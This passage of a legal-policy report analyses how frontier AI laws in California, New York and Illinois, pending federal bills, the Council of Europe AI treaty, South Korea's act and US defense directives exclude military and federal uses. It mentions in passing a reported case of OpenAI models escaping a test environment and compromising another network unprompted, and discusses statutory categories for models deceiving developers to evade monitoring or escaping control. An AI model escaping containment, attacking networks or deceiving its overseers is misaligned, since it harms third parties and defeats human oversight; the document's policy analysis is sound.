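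The bigger change was the new exclusion for "Lawful activity of the federal government", in section 22757.11(c)(2)(B), which legislators added late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated September 11, 2025, lists the exclusion among the changes made since the committee had approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The phrase was in the September 5 version, about a week before the hearing.

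The committee's synopsis gives one reason for all the changes, "To address opposition concerns." It gives no separate reason for the federal exclusion and does not identify who asked for it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted amendments. Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid a constitutional dispute with the federal government, or to spare companies from publishing their thoughts on military operations, but both are guesses.

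The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited reporting of some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, which matters a good deal for military accidents.

### New York and Illinois

In March 2026, New York replaced the text of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with a version much closer to California's law. The new version defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law and repeats its exclusion for lawful federal activity.

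New York's statute has no clause on federal contracts. If a Pentagon contract forbids a developer to disclose an incident, the statute does not excuse the developer from reporting it, so the developer would have to rely on federal law. New York also requires the report within 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, while California allows 15 days after discovery.

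New York's act covers only a "person", which it defines as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. A federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would therefore have no duties under the act. SB 1047 had the same definition. SB 53 does not define the word, but a court would be very unlikely to apply a California statute to a federal laboratory.

New York's act exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state supports, and colleges doing academic research on AI. It has no outright exemption for defense contractors.

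Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires outside audits. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, reports that legislators largely modeled the act on the other two. Illinois therefore probably excludes lawful federal activity as well, though the laws' general similarity doesn't confirm that its definitions contain the same exclusion.

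If Illinois uses the same definition, its audits would do little about military risks. The auditors assess whether a company complies with the act, and a company could comply even if its framework ignores lawful federal uses. The audits also do not start until January 1, 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect.

### One cyberattack, four operators

To see the effect of the exclusion, suppose a frontier model, acting with no meaningful human oversight, breaks into a computer network, spreads to others and destroys $1.5 billion worth of data and equipment, but nobody is hurt. Such spreading is plausible. According to the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised another organization's network without any instruction to do so.

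The attack fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, leaving aside who ran the model. It causes more than $1 billion in damage, and the definition covers cyberattacks conducted without meaningful oversight. Damage to intangible property such as data counts, but a fall in a victim's share price does not. The company that made the model must also have contributed materially to the harm through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Supplying the model to somebody else counts as deployment, so a company can meet this condition without taking part in the attack.

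The definition requires a "single incident", and a company might still dispute that an attack which spread through dozens of firms over a month was one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, left that requirement out.

Assuming that it was one incident, the result depends on the operator:

| Who ran the model | What decides the case | Is it a catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
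|---|---|---|
| A federal agency acting lawfully | The exclusion applies | No |
| A federal agency acting unlawfully | The activity is not "lawful" | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable |
| A foreign army | It is not part of "the federal government" | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable |
| A state agency | It is not part of "the federal government" | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable |

The table simplifies the federal agency's case, because SB 53 does not specify which country's law an activity has to comply with. Hacking a foreign network nearly always breaks the law of the country where the network is. If foreign law counted, the exclusion would cover hardly any offensive cyber operations, so lawmakers presumably meant American law.

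Accidents are harder to classify. Suppose the agency had authority to disable one server, and the model also attacked a hundred companies without being told to. The developer could argue that the danger still came from a lawful activity, since accidents are a risk that lawful activities create. The Attorney General could answer that no official authorized the attack on the companies, so it was never the government's lawful activity. The developer's reading fits the act's wording slightly better, but section 5(b) requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the Attorney General.

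If the agency had no authority for the operation, the exclusion does not apply. The developer could still argue that it had no reason to foresee a federal agency breaking the law. It might also have no way to find out whether the operation was legal, because the order behind a secret operation is usually classified and a court could take years to rule on it. The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so it would probably ask the agency whether the operation was legal and accept the answer.

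The exclusion does not cover foreign armies, even an American ally's army acting in self-defense. If a foreign army stole the model, the developer's "storage" of it may have contributed to the harm, so the developer cannot assume that the theft puts the attack outside the definition. In a joint operation by American and allied forces, someone would have to determine whose activity caused the damage.

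State agencies get no exclusion either, so the treatment of a National Guard unit can depend on whether it is under state or federal command. A Guard cyber unit acting on a governor's orders is part of a state government. If the president calls the unit into federal service, its lawful work becomes federal activity, and the developer may leave the danger from that work out of its assessment, even though the same people are using the same model.

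SB 53 is also unclear about private contractors because, unlike the EU AI Act, it refers only to the federal government's activity. A contractor carrying out an agency's direct orders would have a good argument that the activity is the government's, but a company running the operation at its own discretion would have a weaker one.

### Incidents a developer must still report

The exclusion applies to "catastrophic risk", and the duty to report depends on a different term, "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds of these:

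- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that results in death or bodily injury

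The entries on harm and deception rely on the definition of catastrophic risk, so that definition's federal exclusion applies to them too. The entries on loss of control and on weights do not mention catastrophic risk and have no exception for the federal government.

Suppose a model used in a lawful federal cyberattack escapes its operators' control, reaches a hospital and shuts down equipment, injuring a patient. The developer would have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. If no one were injured, the developer would have nothing to report, even if the model destroyed $1.5 billion of property. Lawmakers probably did not plan this difference, which arises because one definition has a federal exclusion and another covers injuries of any size.

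SB 53 does not define loss of control. A model that attacks a hospital because an officer typed the wrong address has followed its operator's instructions, while one that picks new targets against its instructions has clearly escaped control. A model that is ordered to spread "wherever useful" and interprets the order far more broadly than anybody expected is harder to classify.

The entry on deception covers only tricks "against the frontier developer". On a government network, the agency's staff may do the monitoring, so the entry might not cover a model that fooled them, as in case D, even without the federal exclusion.

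A developer also has to know about an incident before it can report it. The state laws put duties on the company that trained the model but none on the agency that runs it, so the agency does not have to tell the company or the state when something goes wrong. The reporting duty is therefore most useful when the model runs on the company's servers or the company's engineers help operate it. If a copy on an isolated government network injured people, its developer might never find out.

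Much of the law still applies as usual to a company with federal customers. Safety tests mostly measure what a model can do. If a company is worried about criminals and tests whether its model can hack networks without human help, it has done much of the work needed to test for military accidents. The exclusion lets the company skip tests specific to military use, such as how the model behaves with a federal agency's own hacking tools or after the company has removed the model's usual refusals.

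The company must also publish a transparency report whenever it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party. SB 53 does not exclude federal agencies from the meaning of "third party", so a special version for the Pentagon could require a public report, with redactions to protect national security. If the version's existence is secret, redaction will not be enough and the company will need to rely on the contract clause.

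The exclusion weakens SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. The law protects certain safety employees who warn the authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but its whistleblower chapter repeats the federal exclusion. An employee who tells the Attorney General that a lawful military use of the company's model could kill thousands of people cannot rely on this protection. It still covers an employee who reports that the company broke one of its SB 53 duties, for example by hiding an injury. California's general whistleblower law also still applies.

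### What a federal contract can override

The contract clause can remove duties that the exclusion leaves in place. Suppose an intelligence agency's contract forbids the developer to tell any outsider how the agency uses the model, and the developer then learns that the model has escaped control and injured the hospital patient. Sending California a full report would breach the contract, so under section 5(d) the contract overrides the state's requirement.

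A developer's contract with an agency overrides SB 53's reporting duty only where the two conflict. The state's form requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If the contract lets the company acknowledge that an incident happened, the company should still file a bare notice. If the contract makes the whole relationship secret, even a bare notice would breach it. A milder term, such as a duty to consult the agency before telling anyone, would not "strictly" conflict with SB 53 as long as the agency replied within the 15-day reporting period.

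California already exempts these incident reports from its public records law and requires officials to strongly consider national security before sharing them with anyone else. But state officials do not automatically have clearance to see classified information, and giving it to them without permission could be a federal crime regardless of the contract's terms. SB 53 lets companies redact documents they publish, but that power does not extend to incident reports.

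The clause sets no standard for the contract. The agency does not have to show that secrecy is necessary, and the contract can be signed after the incident. A company that would rather not report accidents has little reason to resist a broad secrecy term. An agency may have good reasons to want reports for itself, but section 5(d) does not require the contract to make the company report to anyone else in place of the state.

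Federal contract policy can therefore change how much of SB 53 applies. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum in which the president tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI rapidly. The memorandum also includes provisions on vendor control and contract accountability. If agencies turn such provisions into standard contract terms, those terms could suspend parts of SB 53 without a vote in the state legislature.

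This is a particular weakness in laws that rely on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is reasonable for commercial models, since customers, critics and competitors can read what a company publishes. It is much less persuasive for a secret military version, because little information reaches the public and possibly none reaches the state government.

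New York developers have a harder time avoiding a report, because they need a federal law that overrides the state's. They would easily find one for classified information, but would have more trouble if they relied on an ordinary confidentiality term in an unclassified contract. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from some state lawsuits over its design, but only if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment conformed to them. *Boyle* may not help developers, because a duty to send New York a short report does not conflict with a model's design.

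If the federal government creates an equivalent reporting rule, both states let their regulators accept federal reports in place of state ones. California would then require nothing more from the developer, but New York would require the developer to send the state copies of its federal reports when it files them, which could cause a dispute if the federal system were classified.

### What the Constitution lets a state do

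Neither state could have regulated the Pentagon, even without an exclusion. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court has used that principle to protect federal operations from state interference. States may not regulate the federal government directly unless Congress agrees, a rule called intergovernmental immunity. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the court held that Maryland could not require a federal mail truck driver to get a state license. A California law that required the Air Force to test a model before using it would fail for the same reason.

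A state can regulate companies that supply the federal government, but it may not single them out for worse treatment, and its rules must yield if they conflict with federal law. SB 53 acknowledges the second limit in section 5(e). Courts can uphold neutral rules for suppliers. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld rules that made liquor suppliers report their shipments and label bottles bound for military bases, although the federal government had complained that the labels would raise its costs.

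The liquor case suggests that a state can require some reporting from companies that sell to the armed forces, but a state cannot control what the federal government does with its suppliers. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that California's ban on private immigration detention centers probably violated the Constitution, because it would have stopped the federal government from running detention the way it had chosen.

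SB 53's duties look more like the liquor rules than the detention ban, since the law does not forbid a company to sell a model to anyone. The Constitution therefore explains why California put no duties on federal agencies, but it does not fully explain the exclusion for lawful federal activity. California could have tried to require companies to cover military uses in their own risk assessments. The federal government would probably have sued, and it would have had a stronger case than it did over liquor, because an assessment of a cyber operation can reveal far more than a count of bottles. Lawmakers avoided that lawsuit by adding the exclusion, but they also gave up a requirement that the courts might have upheld.

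### The federal bills of 2026

Unlike the states, Congress can regulate both federal agencies and their suppliers, but its first major bill on frontier models copied the states' exclusion. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk. This exclusion is a policy choice in a federal bill, though in a state law it might reflect constitutional caution.

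The July text is stricter about incidents, because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed. The $1.5 billion cyberattack would therefore qualify if the model had escaped its operators' control, even if a federal agency was acting lawfully and no patient was injured. A case like the OpenAI models' escape from their test environment would also qualify, whereas SB 53's loss-of-control entry would cover it only if somebody got hurt.

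Under the July bill, licensed private organizations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, but the bill does not limit benefits in the same way. On a literal reading, an assessor could count a model's value to the armed forces as a benefit but could not count the danger of the same lawful use as a risk. Congress could fix this inconsistency by excluding military uses from both sides of the assessment, or by counting them on both sides and letting assessors with security clearance examine them.

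Two more bills appeared at the end of the year, along with a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their plans on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and followed it with a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act.

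*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The federal exclusions in California's and New York's laws would therefore remain, whichever of them Congress passed. The comparison does not discuss defense or intelligence uses. The mechanisms it describes could cover many models that the military buys, but how many would depend on each bill's definitions and exceptions.

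MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its effect on military models would depend largely on what counts as a release. If delivery to an intelligence agency's closed network counted, the regulator would see the model before the agency used it. If only public or commercial release counted, a company could supply the agency with a model without ever submitting it for approval.

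The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. This looks more promising for military versions, because the evaluators would see the underlying model before any customer did, and federal employees can get security clearance. It would be less useful if the agency receiving the model made large changes to it after delivery. The revised FRONTIER Act and MONITOR would rely on independent organizations, whose staff would need clearance to examine a classified version.

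The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the cyberattack example, the companies that lost data and equipment might be able to sue the developer. The California and New York laws give them no comparable right, since only state officials can seek penalties. A lawsuit over a secret operation would still be difficult. The developer could try the *Boyle* defense if the agency had specified the relevant features, and the government could ask the court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

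If Commerce had the power to block models and wanted to stop one that the Pentagon was already using, the president, who oversees both the commerce and defense secretaries, could privately decide in the Pentagon's favor. A statute could make that harder by requiring Commerce to send a classified notice to the congressional intelligence or armed services committees whenever an agency kept using a model that Commerce had found dangerous.

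If Congress passed the SAFE AI draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Until those measures started, the state laws would still let a developer leave lawful federal uses out of its catastrophic risk assessment.

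## Exclusions in other countries and in the Council of Europe treaty

Many governments outside the EU also exclude military and security uses from their AI rules, though the exclusions differ in scope. The main international example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries and is separate from the EU.

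### What Article 3 of the treaty leaves out

Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may apply the same principles or deal with the risks in some other way. The article makes exceptions for national defense, national security and research.

The treaty excludes defense outright: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under the security exception, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions.

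The words "not required" let each government choose whether to apply the treaty to national security. A country could put its intelligence service's AI under the same supervisor as its welfare software, and it would then be applying the treaty. It could do the same for its army's AI, but only under national law. Few governments are likely to do either, so the reference to human rights probably matters more than the choice.

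That reference adds little new law, because human rights treaties already bind these governments. Its main use is to stop a government from arguing that the exception permits what those treaties forbid. According to a Council of Europe explanatory report (2024), for example, security work that interferes with people's rights needs a basis in law and must be necessary and proportionate where the underlying treaty requires it.

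A government that uses the exception is exempt from the treaty's more practical duties. Under Article 16, parties must require tests of AI systems, where appropriate, before first use and after significant modifications. Under Article 26, they must have an independent body that checks compliance. In case C, human rights law might still forbid the intelligence agency to endanger hospital patients, at least if that law protects people abroad. But the treaty would not require anyone to test beforehand whether the hacking agent could spread to a hospital.

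It is unclear what happens if a government breaks the human rights condition. On a strict reading, the government would lose the exception and have to apply the whole treaty. The phrase "with the understanding that" could also be read as a statement of what the parties expect of each other. This may not matter much in practice, since the treaty leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose. A victim would usually do better to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court.

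Critics objected to the security exception before governments had finished negotiating. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs (CINGO), argued that human rights treaties treat national security as a reason to limit certain rights, not as a blanket exception. When a treaty only allows limits, a government that taps a phone must be able to show a court that the tap was lawful and necessary, but a blanket exception removes any need to justify it under the treaty. In Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou also finds the exception hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no equivalent.

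The final text partly addresses this objection. Courts can still require governments to justify their actions under the older human rights treaties, so the exclusion frees governments only from the additional duties specific to AI. Losing those duties may weaken protection against surveillance only modestly in countries with strong courts, but it weakens protection against accidents more, because the duties include testing.

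### How wide the treaty's exceptions are

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exception a "blanket exemption", but misquotes it as covering "national interests", which would be far wider. The exception is still broad. It applies to companies as well as agencies, and an activity only has to be "related to" national security to qualify. The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts a system only if it serves military, defense or national-security purposes exclusively.

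The explanatory report narrows this exception somewhat by limiting it to activities insofar as they relate to national security. The treaty therefore still covers a dual-use system when it is intended for other purposes. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. These limits are sensible, but the report is, by its own description, an aid to understanding the treaty and not an authoritative interpretation.

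The explanatory report gives no such limits for national defense. According to it, the drafters took the wording from the organization's founding statute of 1949, which puts national defense outside the Council of Europe's work. This reasoning resembles the argument that the EU has no power over its members' armies, and it has a similar weakness. The Council of Europe also produced the European Convention on Human Rights, and in 2011 the convention's court ruled that it protected civilians in Basra during British military operations in Iraq. The statute evidently does not keep soldiers out of every Council of Europe treaty. The drafters could probably have added the human rights condition to the defense clause too. Instead, only the explanatory report mentions that other international law still covers defense.

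The hacking operation in case C could fall under either clause. If an intelligence agency runs it to protect national security, the human rights condition applies. If a military cyber unit runs the same operation as part of a war, it is probably a defense matter, which the treaty does not cover. Human rights law binds the government either way, so the victims' legal position may be the same.

The research exception covers AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless somebody tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that tests a hacking agent on a sealed network can use the exception, but it may lose it by connecting the agent to the internet, where the agent could reach a hospital's network. The treaty's provisions on safe innovation and on sharing information about risks still apply to the sealed test. These limits don't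 restrict an intelligence agency's own experiments, because the agency can use the security exception instead.

### Who has ratified it

The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and Ukraine, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes the EU as the first party.

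Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so three member states and one other signatory still have to ratify. If they all did so in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, after a waiting period.

When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act. A company whose system falls under the Act's military exclusion is therefore unlikely to face new duties from the treaty. In proposing ratification, the European Commission (2025) described national security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention", subject to human rights law. This is looser than the treaty's wording, under which parties are "not required" to apply it to such activities but may choose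 to, and it suggests that officials may make little use of that choice.

### South Korea's exclusion by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 4 excludes AI that serves only national defense or security, but only if a presidential decree designates it.

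English summaries disagree on whether a system must be both developed and used exclusively for these purposes to be excluded. Chambers' *A New Era for AI* describes systems "developed and used exclusively" for them, while a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, has "developed or used solely". If a company builds a language model for the public and the army uses a copy only for military planning, the copy stays under the act on the first reading, because nobody developed it exclusively for defense, but on the second the government could designate it and remove it.

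Designation by decree has an advantage over the EU's approach, in which a company or ministry first judges for itself whether its purpose is exclusively military. If the decree names clear categories, suppliers and journalists can look them up. But the executive issues the decree, so the officials who want an exemption may also help write it. They still cannot lawfully exempt a system that also has ordinary civilian uses, because the purpose requirement is in the statute.

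No part of South Korea's AI act applies to an excluded system. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists the act's main duties as transparency, safety, and extra responsibilities for "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments. APC (2025), a report on AI in South Korea from a network of digital rights groups, counts the exclusion among the most disputed parts of the law, along with the lack of any banned practices.

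Deleting the exclusion would not automatically extend South Korea's high-impact duties to weapons, and the same is true of the EU's high-risk duties. The high-impact list in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes drinking water, medical devices, the operation of nuclear facilities and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. It names no military use, such as detecting incoming missiles, though the government can add areas by decree.

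### National security systems in the United States

The US federal government has rules for its own use of AI, which come mostly from the White House and not from Congress. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, told them to take precautions with "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The precautions include:

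- testing before use and monitoring afterwards
- a written assessment of the likely effects
- training for operators and suitable human oversight
- a way for affected people to seek a review or appeal

Agencies had to stop using high-impact AI that did not meet these requirements, unless a senior official granted a waiver. None of these rules applied to AI used as a component of a "national security system".

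Congress had defined "national security system" years earlier in a law on information security. The term covers information systems that an agency, or somebody acting for it, uses for intelligence, for code-making and code-breaking related to national security, or for the command and control of military forces. It also covers equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, systems critical to directly fulfilling military or intelligence missions, and any system that the government protects at all times under procedures for classified information.

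If an American agency were responsible, all four test cases would probably involve such a system. The targeting software in case A is part of a weapon, the warning tool in case B supports military command, and the agent in case C carries out intelligence work. The model in case D would qualify because of the classified network, even if it only wrote routine reports.

The definition exempts particular systems rather than whole departments. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software does not count as critical to a military mission, so the Pentagon's ordinary office systems can fall under the civilian rules. A mostly civilian department can also have national security systems, as the Department of Energy does for its work on nuclear weapons. If an agency used the same commercial model to sort benefit claims and to summarize intercepted messages, it would have to take the precautions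 only for the claims.

The reference to classified information is the weakest part of this arrangement as a safety rule, because a model that misleads its operators is no less dangerous on a classified network, where fewer people can notice.

Congress originally used the term "national security system" to decide who would set security standards for these systems. Agencies must still protect them against intruders, under standards that defense and intelligence officials oversee. Using the same definition for AI exempted these systems from the civilian precautions, though the government has issued separate directives on their use of AI. The president can change both those directives and the civilian rules, so even without the exemption, a later administration could withdraw any AI safeguards for these systems.

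The treaty and the two countries draw their lines in these ways:

| Rule | What the exclusion depends on | Who applies it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, national security | Purpose | Each government | Human rights law and respect for democratic institutions |
| Treaty, national defense | Subject matter | Each government | Other international law, but nothing in the treaty |
| Treaty, research | Stage of development and type of test | Each government | Provisions on safe innovation and sharing information |
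| South Korea | Exclusive purpose and designation | The government, by decree | Other laws, but nothing in the act |
| US rules for federal agencies | Function of the system, or its classification | The agency, using a statutory definition | Information security duties and separate directives |

### How common exclusions are, and how much they remove

The broadest comparison is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions, including Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the EU. The study supports calling exclusions common, but Schwab and colleagues did not publish a count, so it does not establish what share of countries has one.

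The study's other results suggest that many of these exclusions remove less than they seem to. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the study's four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding duty for developers to evaluate their models, which the study treats separately from assessing systemic risk.

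A country might therefore change very little by deleting its military exclusion. In case D, a developer outside the EU would often have no civilian duty to evaluate the model, so deleting the exclusion would not extend any duty to the classified copy. A legislature would have to create the duty and then apply it to military versions.

### Secret rules and missing rules

Schwab and colleagues searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and submitted the results for each jurisdiction to an outside expert. They recorded a provision as absent only after both steps. If they could not complete a search, they recorded the coverage as uncertain. A "confirmed absence" means that this procedure found no provision, but one could still exist somewhere in the country's law.

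The search left out defense and national security because so many rules in those areas are unpublished that it could not have shown whether a missing rule was secret or did not exist. A count of published rules would also have made open governments look better regulated than secretive ones, regardless of what their armies did.

Researchers can usually establish that no civilian AI law covers the missile-warning tool in case B, since democracies publish their statutes. It is much harder to show that nothing governs the tool, because the air force may have a classified order that requires officers to confirm every warning with a second, independent sensor. Researchers can accurately claim only that no published rule requires this, and even that claim requires a search of the country's defense policy in its own language.

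How much a failed search proves depends on how much the country's ministry publishes. If a ministry regularly publishes its directives on weapons, finding none on warning software is fair evidence that it has not made a general rule, though it could have a classified one. If the ministry publishes almost nothing, the failed search is almost no evidence.

Defenders of the exclusions can fairly use this point against critics who assume that secret programs have no rules. But an unpublished rule is not a proven safeguard, because outsiders cannot know whether it is strict, whether officers follow it, or whether anyone has waived it. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could at least confirm that the rule exists.

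## Whether defense policy constrains autonomous weapons

Defenders of the military exclusions say that armed forces already have their own rules for AI. The United States is a good place to test this claim because it publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), deals directly with weapons like the drone swarm in case A, which strays from its zone and kills many civilians.

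How far a defense policy on autonomous weapons constrains a military depends on whom it binds, who checks compliance, who can waive it, what happens when someone breaks it, and whether the public can see it. The same questions apply to a presidential memorandum, an alliance's principles or a weapons review.

### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, and a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general type of target, such as a model of tank, is not specific enough. The drones in case A look for any vehicle in the zone, so they are autonomous weapons.

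The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore covers neither the hacking agent in case C nor the warning tool in case B. Software that only suggests targets to an officer at headquarters probably falls outside it too, unless the software is part of a weapon.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on how the armed forces intend to use it. A drone whose software can choose its own targets counts as semi-autonomous, and avoids the strictest approval process, if they intend to use it only against targets that a person has picked. Commanders need that approval before they can later use the drone autonomously. But switching it to autonomous use might take only a change to a software setting, whereas making an ordinary missile autonomous used to mean rebuilding it. Just Security's *The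 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories, which could lead to dangerous oversights when armies deploy the weapons.

### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The article predates the 2023 revision, but the revised text doesn't contain the phrase either. An officer who chooses the area, the time and the type of target before launching a swarm may have exercised enough judgment to comply.

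Other requirements in the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intent. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. Its controls must show operators its status and how to switch its functions off. A drone that flies out of its zone and keeps attacking does not meet these requirements.

The directive allows some risk of failure. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for an acceptable level. That figure matters especially for a swarm. If each of 300 drones had a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, and their errors were independent, there would be three wrong strikes on average and only about a 5 percent chance of none. But drones that run the same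 software may all make the same mistake at once, so a low average error rate could hide a small chance of many people being killed by mistake.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the department is serious about having policies for these weapons, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

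### Senior review and the ways around it

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

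Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps the weapon within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must see evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. The armed forces must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and must have a way to monitor changes that could cause failures. Lawyers must have finished a full review.

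A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This partly answers the question of which updates should trigger a fresh check, which the experts in Geneva left open. But the service that wants the update will usually decide whether a difference is substantial. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but under the directive it does so when a service asks. Everyone in the group must be a federal employee or a serving member of the armed forces.

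Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, also against equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

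These weapons still need testing and must allow for human judgment. The exemption for local defense makes sense, since a crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond. But it covers the kind of weapon behind some of the best-known accidents with automated fire. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three aircrew, although soldiers were supervising the system. The accidents show that a supervisor can trust a machine too much, particularly under pressure, but they aren't evidence that the directive failed, because its first version came nine years later. Counter-drone weapons often fall into the same category. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the department's lengthy approval processes for buying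 and fielding them.

The drones in case A fit none of the exemptions, because they search for targets instead of defending something. The army could still avoid senior review by getting a waiver. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers.

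A waiver applies only to the senior review, not to the directive's separate requirements for testing, human judgment and legal review. But the secretary can change those requirements too, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive them.

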